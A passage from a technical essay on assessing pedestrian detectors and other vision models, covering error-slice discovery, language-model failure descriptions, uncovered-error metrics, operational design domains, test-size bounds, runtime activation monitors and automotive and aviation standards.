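Earlier researchers had often judged a slice by how well one description fitted its images. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between the number of images a description fitted and whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices.

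The way the algorithms choose images probably explains this. Suppose 500 pedestrians in the test footage carry umbrellas, and the detector misses 35 of them, its usual 7%. An algorithm that favours errors may put 20 of those 35 into one slice. Every image in the slice will show an umbrella and be an error, yet the detector is no worse with umbrellas than without them. To find this out, someone has to collect images of pedestrians with umbrellas that the detector found as well as ones it missed.

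The study is small, and its participants were not experts on the images. An engineer who knows the camera and the roads might write better descriptions. But she would still face the umbrella problem, because it arises before anyone looks at the images.

Language models can write these descriptions, but they also make mistakes. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters the errors of object detectors using both the object and an area around it twice the size. A vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language model summarises the answers into a description of the cluster. According to the summary of one cluster, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The researchers thought it more likely that the towels and pillows were partly hiding the dog, or that the detector had found only part of it. Most of the descriptions of single images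 were sound, so the mistake seems to have been introduced in the summary.

The tool lets experts correct such descriptions and create their own slices. One of the six experts who tried it noticed a dense group of pictures of people with horses, which the algorithm had not picked out. When he made it into a slice, only 32% of the person detector's boxes there were correct. Some of the errors experts found were faults in the dataset, such as cars that annotators had not marked. An assessor has to remove these before counting the detector's errors.

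### Starting from a sentence

An engineer can avoid interpreting clusters by listing possible failures first and then testing each one. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to run these tests with sentences instead of pictures of the failure. CLIP turns images and sentences into points in the same space, so a classifier that takes CLIP's image points as input can also take its sentence points. An engineer can check whether a bird classifier relies on the background by giving it sentences about a species with and without "on the ocean" and comparing the predictions.

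This works because the points for images differ from those for matching sentences by a nearly constant offset, which is perpendicular to the directions in which either set varies. Training a linear classifier on the images can make it insensitive to this offset. The researchers report that their method found failures caused by patterns they had deliberately built into the training data, such as waterbirds nearly always appearing on water.

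An ordinary pedestrian detector does not take CLIP's points as input, so the method does not apply to it directly. The method would also help little with the clothing texture if CLIP does not register that texture.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, test sentences on real images, and their method works for detection and segmentation. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists likely failures for the task, such as "bicycle at night". To add failures specific to the dataset, a vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring properties into further sentences.
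2. A vision-language model looks at each object, or at the region of each error, and answers whether the sentence applies. The relative strength of "yes" and "no" gives a score between 0 and 1.
3. Among regions scoring above 0.5, the method sorts by score and fits a straight line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows.
4. It keeps the sentence if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2.

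If bicycles at night are really a weakness, errors should become more common as images match that description more closely. This test rules out some plausible guesses. For example, errors on "very distant cars" showed no consistent trend, so the method rejected that description. The test was inconclusive for cars almost completely hidden by trees, because there were too few of them.

Taking the steepest slope is a lenient rule, however. Suppose a window holds five pedestrians with scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the detector misses only the fourth. That one miss produces a slope of 2, ten times the threshold. The rule can also reject a real weakness if the detector fails equally often at every score above 0.5. The researchers tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a significant result. It did about as well, with a combined score for precision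 and recall of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and its results stayed stable after a correction for testing many sentences. An assessor would do better to use that version and report the error rate alongside the trend.

### How well the sentences matched known failures

To evaluate the method, the researchers built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. They collected the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, and three experienced researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to which kind.

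The main measure is the fraction of the ten images a method ranks highest for a known failure that belong to that failure. For detection, GH-ESD averaged 0.73, while the best competing method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes, averaged 0.63. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). For segmentation, it averaged 0.805, with a perfect score on 8 of the 21 failures and zero on one, surfboards lying on land.

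GH-ESD also produced far fewer sentences than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666, and an inspector could read 102 in an afternoon. Of GH-ESD's sentences, 74% matched a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Together, GH-ESD's sentences covered 90% of the known failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and it had also written GH-ESD's sentences, so the comparison may favour GH-ESD somewhat.

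Much of the method's success came from what language models already know about difficult pictures. Sentences written from the task description alone scored 0.62, those drawn from the dataset alone scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. The benchmark's designers also chose failures they could put into words. The scores therefore show that a language model can anticipate the kinds of failure experts would name, but they give little reason to think it would propose a failure caused by a cue nobody has noticed.

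The benchmark can't be used to find such failures either, because the researchers replaced the model's output with the correct answer for every error that fitted none of their descriptions. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the errors that someone assessing a vocabulary would want to count.

### Counting the errors that no description covers

A list of weak slices says little about how many errors lie outside it. An assessor can measure this with two figures.

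The simpler measure is the share of errors that fall in no weak slice. She should report it together with the share of pedestrians that the slices contain, because a slice that contained every pedestrian would leave out no errors but be useless as a description. A pedestrian who falls in several slices must be counted only once.

The other figure is how much better the attributes predict errors than a constant rate does. Let e_i be 1 if the detector misses pedestrian i and 0 if it finds them. Let p_i be the miss rate predicted from that pedestrian's attributes, and m the average miss rate. Then

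R = 1 − Σ(e_i − p_i)² / Σ(e_i − m)²

R is 0 if the attributes don't help predict the detector's misses and 1 if they predict every miss. It resembles the completeness of a concept list, but it measures how well the attributes predict the detector's errors rather than its correct answers.

Suppose a fifth of pedestrians wear dark clothing, and a detector misses 21% of them and 3.5% of the rest, or 7% overall. Pedestrians in dark clothing then account for 60% of the misses. Predicting a 7% chance of a miss for every pedestrian gives an average squared error of 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.0651. Using each group's own rate lowers it to 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.035 × 0.965, or 0.0602, so R is about 0.075. The description identifies a group that the detector misses six times as often as everyone else, but it gives a person little idea which pedestrians the detector will miss, because the detector finds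 79% of those in dark clothing.

Both figures have to come from footage that wasn't used to choose the slices. Suppose an engineer searches 162 slices of 100 pedestrians each, and the true miss rate is 7% in all of them. If the slices were independent, one or two would show at least 14 misses, twice the average, by chance. She should also split the footage by journey, because neighbouring frames from one drive show the same pedestrian in nearly the same position.

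No published study of driving perception appears to report either figure. The tables from Gannamaneni and colleagues allow a rough estimate for two of their models, because in each case one broad slice contains all of the top five. In BDD100k, the "not blurry" slice holds about 98 of some 128 errors, so about 24% of the errors lie outside it. In Cityscapes, the "dark skin" slice holds about 59 of 111, so 47% lie outside it. With that attribute alone, R would be about 0.05 for BDD100k and 0.02 for Cityscapes.

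These estimates are fragile because they rest on corrected error rates and come from the same images as the search. The correction made the difference behind the BDD100k rate more than five times as large. Weak slices further down the list would cover some of the remaining errors, and more attributes would raise R. On the other hand, the researchers had already removed the smallest pedestrians, whom a detector is most likely to miss, and they did not count false alarms. Still, the estimates show that the calculation needs only data that such studies already collect.

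A large remainder weakens any claim that the listed conditions mark the limits of safe use, but it does not prove that unnamed cues caused the remaining errors. Some may come from faulty annotations, and others may each have a separate cause. To find out how much of the remainder is systematic, the assessor could train a second model to predict the misses from the detector's own activations and calculate R for it on the same held-out footage. If R is 0.075 for the attributes and 0.25 for the activations, the errors follow a pattern that the attributes do not express. If R is 0.075 for both, either there is no further pattern or the second model failed to find it.

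The remainder also depends on which footage she tests. A detector that relies on clothing texture may make few errors before the camera supplier changes its compression, and the list may cover most of them. After the change, the detector may miss people of every age, in every colour of clothing and at every distance, and no attribute on the list will separate the people it misses from those it finds. She can check for this in advance by recalculating both figures on compressed copies of the same footage.

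## Setting limits of competence by describable conditions

Suppose the assessor has tested the pedestrian detector on urban roads in daylight, in dry weather and light rain, with pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, and the detector missed few of them. The manufacturer could now promise any of three things in its declaration, and the test supports them to very different degrees.

An average guarantee limits the miss rate over all pedestrians who meet the conditions. SMIRK's limit of 7% for nearby pedestrians, for example, would allow a detector to miss everyone on crutches, as long as there are few of them.

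A subgroup guarantee limits the miss rate for every named group, such as children or adults in dark clothing, so it still protects people if the mix of pedestrians changes. If the detector misses at most 3% of each group, and the groups together include everyone, it misses at most 3% overall, whatever the size of each group.

An every-image guarantee promises the right output on each image that meets the conditions, regardless of how often that image occurs. Such a guarantee is almost certainly false for ordinary networks because of adversarial examples. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image don't change the network's output. But *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing checks of this kind cover only a small neighbourhood of each original image.

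### A factor that the conditions leave free

Suppose that 10% of the test images contain an unnamed factor, which might be an unusually weak clothing texture. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians when the factor is present and 1% when it is absent. The test therefore gives a miss rate of

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

which is well within a limit of 7%. Then the camera supplier updates its software, and the factor appears in 40% of images. The miss rate becomes

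0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 1% = 8.6%

The detector exceeds the limit once the factor's share passes about 32%, even though the roads are still urban, the light is good, and the pedestrians are tall enough.

A subgroup guarantee can fail in the same way. If the factor is equally common among children and adults, and among people in dark and light clothing, the test rate is 2.9% for every group. After the update, every group's rate rises to 8.6%. A search for weak slices finds none before or after the update.

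Named factors can become more common too, but the assessor can then recalculate the miss rate. The earlier detector misses 21% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 3.5% of the rest. For a city where 40% of people wear dark clothing, she can calculate from the same test that it will miss 10.5% of pedestrians. She can't do this for the unnamed factor, because she doesn't know how common it is or the miss rates with and without it.

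The argument assumes that the factor affects the miss rate, that the stated conditions don't restrict it, that how often it occurs can change between testing and use, and that the miss rates with and without it each stay constant. The last assumption is a simplification, since an update that weakened the texture might also sharpen outlines and so reduce misses.

The numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't show that any particular detector has such a factor. The medical networks that Mouton and colleagues tested are better evidence that such factors exist than the photographs in *Natural Jammers*. The factor could also be something visible, such as grease on the lens, if the declaration did not mention it.

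Nothing in the argument is specific to images. For any learned system, let z be a factor that the conditions leave free. The error rate under those conditions is

error = Σ P(z | conditions) · error(z)

where the sum runs over the values that z can take. The conditions may limit which values are possible, but they do not fix how often each one occurs. If the error rate depends on z, the overall rate can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values of error(z). A chest X-ray classifier approved for "adults, standing, frontal view" has the same problem if its accuracy depends on how the hospital's scanner processes images.

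*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, including models that handle several types of input, and argues that without one, people who build or deploy a system can't tell when it will stop behaving as intended. That is a good reason to write one, but a domain for a general-purpose model would probably leave far more factors unconstrained than one for a pedestrian detector.

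### What a test without failures establishes

More testing can't solve this problem if the extra images come from the same source. Suppose the detector has a true miss rate of p, and the assessor tests it on n pedestrians who are independent of one another. The probability that it misses none of them is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, she finds the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

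(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the detector finds every one of 3,000 pedestrians, she can put its miss rate below about 0.1%.

The bound depends heavily on whether the images are independent. If the 3,000 images are 100 consecutive frames of each of 30 people, they may give her little more evidence than 30 separate trials would. The bound for 30 trials is about 9.5%, which is above SMIRK's limit.

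The bound also applies only to pedestrians sampled in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the unnamed factor appears in 0.1% of the test footage, and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians when it is present and none when it is absent. The true miss rate is then 0.02%, and the detector has a 55% chance of finding all 3,000 pedestrians. The bound of 0.1% would be correct for that footage. If the factor later appears in 40% of footage, the miss rate becomes 8%, which is 80 times the bound.

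The same limitation applies to detectors that miss some pedestrians in testing, as most do. If a detector misses 29 of 1,000 independent pedestrians, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4%, and if it misses 2,900 of 100,000, the bound is about 3%. The larger test estimates the miss rate before the update more precisely but is no better at predicting the 8.6% rate afterwards.

Subgroup guarantees need much more data. Nine yes-or-no attributes define 512 combinations. To show a miss rate below 1% in one combination, an assessor must test about 300 pedestrians without a miss. Testing all 512 this way takes more than 150,000 pedestrians. If she wants 95% confidence that all 512 bounds hold at once, a standard correction raises this to about 920 per combination, or some 470,000 in total. Even then, her tests cover only combinations of the nine named attributes.

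### Reading a declaration that is silent about something

The manufacturer's declaration does not mention image compression, so an inspector has to decide whether it covers heavily compressed footage. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, discusses the permissive assumption, under which a system may operate with any value of an attribute that its specification does not mention. For example, a specification that omits road types would allow every type of road.

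Shakeri describes the surroundings by a list of attributes, each with a set of possible values. Every situation is one combination of values, such as "motorway, no pedestrian". A specification is a set of statements joined by "and", for example:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The ODD contains every combination that makes all the statements true. To monitor it, the vehicle measures the current values and checks the statements.

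On the permissive reading, the manufacturer has declared its detector fit for any level of compression. The clothing texture is a further problem because it isn't on the list of attributes. Two images that differ only in texture have the same attribute values, so the specification has to include both or exclude both.

Shakeri mentions that more restrictive assumptions are possible but does not develop them. One would require every unmentioned attribute to stay within the range the tests covered. This would keep the manufacturer from promising too much, but nobody could check whether a car had met a condition about unlisted attributes. A workable compromise might be to apply the restrictive reading to parts the manufacturer controls, such as the camera, lens and software, and the permissive reading to the street. The manufacturer would then have to retest the detector whenever it changed any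 of those parts.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) use the term "novelty" for data that fit every stated condition but should not, and attribute such data mainly to missing parameters. In their example, the domain of a model used during take-off specifies only altitude and airspeed. At 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, the model gives a response that would be right for Mach 0.225, because the description omits air temperature.

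They warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data during operation, because if it could, engineers would already have included the relevant parameter in the description. Sometimes a system can detect the data's effect, for instance when an output goes outside its permitted range. That would not help with the pedestrian detector, because "no pedestrian here" is an ordinary output.

### Testing where people will use the system

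An assessor who samples footage from the place of use can measure the effect of a factor without identifying it. If the factor appears in 40% of images there, it will appear in about 40% of a fair sample. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases performance requirements partly on the distribution of inputs and calls for data sampled from a validated operational design domain (ODD).

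This check is probably the most direct protection against a change in the miss rate, and it doesn't need a very large sample. Among 200 pedestrians, the detector in the example would miss about 6 before the update and about 17 after it. But somebody has to mark every pedestrian in the new footage, including those the detector missed, and repeat the work after each relevant change. The check also can't prevent misses that happen before it is done.

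The test sample has to be representative of ordinary use. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that when a model performs poorly at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. This is sensible for training, but a test set with extra night scenes no longer gives the miss rate in ordinary use unless the assessor adjusts for their share. She can make that adjustment because night is a condition she can name. The same engineer said that even finding frames with animals takes deliberate searching, so a representative sample of practical size may contain none.

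### Adding terms for the camera and the image

The manufacturer could also add terms to the declaration that instruments can measure. Kaakai and colleagues include brightness, contrast and blur among the parameters for optical sensors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that translated the stated conditions of an automated landing system into image characteristics. It notes that the boundaries of a system's ODD do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to the learned component. For example, "daylight" is an ODD boundary, whereas a minimum contrast between a coat and the pavement is a boundary in the data.

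For the pedestrian detector, the manufacturer could specify the camera software version, a maximum level of compression and a minimum amount of fine detail. Software can check all three while the car is moving. It is safer to measure compression and detail with a fixed formula than with another network, because the network's scores might carry information about more than the property they are named for, as happens when concept bottleneck models leak.

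Every added condition requires more testing. If the manufacturer divides three new measurements into five ranges each, there are 125 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every combination, with 300 pedestrians for each, would require 37,500 pedestrians and no misses. Keeping the software version fixed requires less testing, but it may delay updates that correct other faults. A list of measurements helps only if the important factor affects at least one of them.

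### Drawing the domain from recorded data

Engineers can also derive the domain from the data they have. Kaakai and colleagues give a learned model its own domain, which may be smaller than that of the system around it. In their take-off example, the larger component has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level, they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The rest of the system then has to keep lower altitudes away from the model or pass them to another function.

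Christensen and colleagues automate the drawing of such a boundary. They treat each recorded set of conditions as an anchor point and give it a function α_i(x), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 as conditions x become less similar. They combine the functions as

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − α_i(x))

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. If two anchors give a new condition values of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, then α(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition lies inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using recorded conditions they had held back.

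They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domains were known. With the threshold set to exclude about 10% of future conditions like those recorded, more than 99% of the test points the method accepted belonged to the correct domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points in the correct domain for one part and 46% for the other, because the recordings did not cover large regions of those domains.

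The method can also exclude a region in the middle of a domain, which a list of minimum and maximum values cannot do. When the researchers excluded a region from one domain, the smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied examples of what to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues say that the resulting domain shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. Unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the domain. They have not evaluated how well the method works when conditions change between development and use. For the pedestrian detector, the main limitation is that the method uses only recorded parameters. If those are time of day, rainfall and pedestrian height, an image has the same α(x) before and after the compression update. A compression parameter would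 distinguish the two versions, but someone would have to think of adding it.

### Requiring performance wherever people can still see

Hu and colleagues set the limit by human performance instead. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect what people recognise, it should not affect the network either. The manufacturer then has to name the change, such as compression, but not the cue that the change removes.

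They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as 0. For all other changes, the value is 1 minus an established measure of how much visual information survives. They tested the approach in three steps:

1. Apply eight transformations, including blur, frost, noise and JPEG compression, to photographs at many different strengths.
2. Show each image to five people for 200 milliseconds, and ask whether it contains a car. About 2,000 people took part in the study.
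3. Find the level of visual change at which people's performance drops significantly, and require the network to perform as well on images changed up to that level as on the originals.

A separate requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change. It needs no correct labels, so it is useful for large amounts of unannotated footage.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small, as when frost reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 99.57% to 99.07%. Others were much larger, as when compression reduced a standard network's accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 pictures from 99.52% to 93.59%. An assessor who ran the same kind of test on the pedestrian detector would have a good chance of discovering, before the camera update, that it depended on the clothing texture.

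The requirement is relative, however. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network passes by being right on a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. The manufacturer would therefore need a separate limit on the overall miss rate. The requirement also covers average performance over sampled changes, so it does not guarantee correct results on every image. A network could meet it and still fail on a rare alteration that people cannot see.

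The human experiments take the most effort, and their thresholds apply to only one task, one transformation and one type of image. For compression, people tolerated a visual change of 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues expect that manufacturers could reuse results for road scenes from the same area, taken with cameras of the same resolution and image quality. A camera update that changes image quality might therefore require new experiments. Their experiments concerned whether a picture contains a car, so thresholds for finding a distant pedestrian could be quite different.

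The assessor would still have to choose the transformations. Hu and colleagues made this choice more systematic with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant but tested only eight transformations, each for a different entry. Transformations that nobody includes remain untested, even if people could easily recognize the altered images.

### Monitoring the network's activations

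No list of conditions or changes is complete, so a manufacturer may want the car itself to detect unfamiliar input. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that this is difficult because the software doesn't have the correct answers during a drive, so it cannot directly observe that the detector has missed someone. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as another sensor, the laws of motion, earlier frames or the network's activations.

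A network's confidence is a poor warning that an input is outside its competence. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95 for about 4,000 of the pictures.

One alternative is a monitor that records each unit in a layer as 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, so four units might give 1011. Engineers store every pattern that occurs in the training data. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of places.

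Such a monitor can react to a change that people have no name for. If the compression update altered activations throughout the image, the monitor might raise an alarm on the first drive. But if the update only stopped the units that respond to the texture from activating, a street with a missed pedestrian could produce nearly the same pattern as an empty street, which the monitor has processed thousands of times. Whether the monitor would raise an alarm depends on the detector, so the assessor should test the monitor on compressed footage and count how many of the missed pedestrians trigger one.

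False alarms are another problem. At ten frames per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of frames will raise an alarm about once every ten seconds. Requiring five suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that half second. The manufacturer also has to decide what the car should do after an alarm, since sudden braking is also risky.

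Even a good monitor for unfamiliar input would not catch every failure within the stated domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, from a rare European sign, which is inside it. The network may not have learned the rare sign from the few training images that show it. If those images are among the stored patterns, the monitor may classify the sign as familiar even though the detector cannot recognise it.

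### What the standards ask for

Shakeri argues that ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for ODD taxonomies, actually classifies the attributes of the wider operational domain, since an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes with its sensors and design. The standard also treats monitoring the ODD as essential, so that the vehicle can decide when to hand over control or carry out a manoeuvre to reduce risk. A common taxonomy makes declarations easier to compare and check, but it can't show that the listed attributes include everything that affects a learned detector.

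ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Kaakai and colleagues judged the draft's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) to be consistent with those in the other automotive documents they reviewed, all of which link the concept to safety. They also explained that aviation can't simply adopt this guidance because it has different certification rules and assurance requirements.

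Aviation's rules on AI are not yet final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), it includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The consultation closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

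EASA also publishes a concept paper on AI, whose June 2026 version extends the guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation. In its framework, EASA expects developers to define an ODD for the learned component as well as for the system around it, which is closer to what the pedestrian case needs. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on how to get from one to the other. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues reported that aviation standards had no rigorous process for developing and validating a learned component's domain, or for checking how well the data cover it.

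A manufacturer can make its declaration more precise without waiting for such a process. Besides the roads, weather and pedestrian height, it could state the camera model and software version, where and when it collected the test footage, how many independent pedestrians the footage contained, and how many the detector missed. It could also state that the miss rate no longer applies if the camera or software changes. The compression update would then suspend the approval until someone repeated the test, even if nobody had identified the clothing texture.
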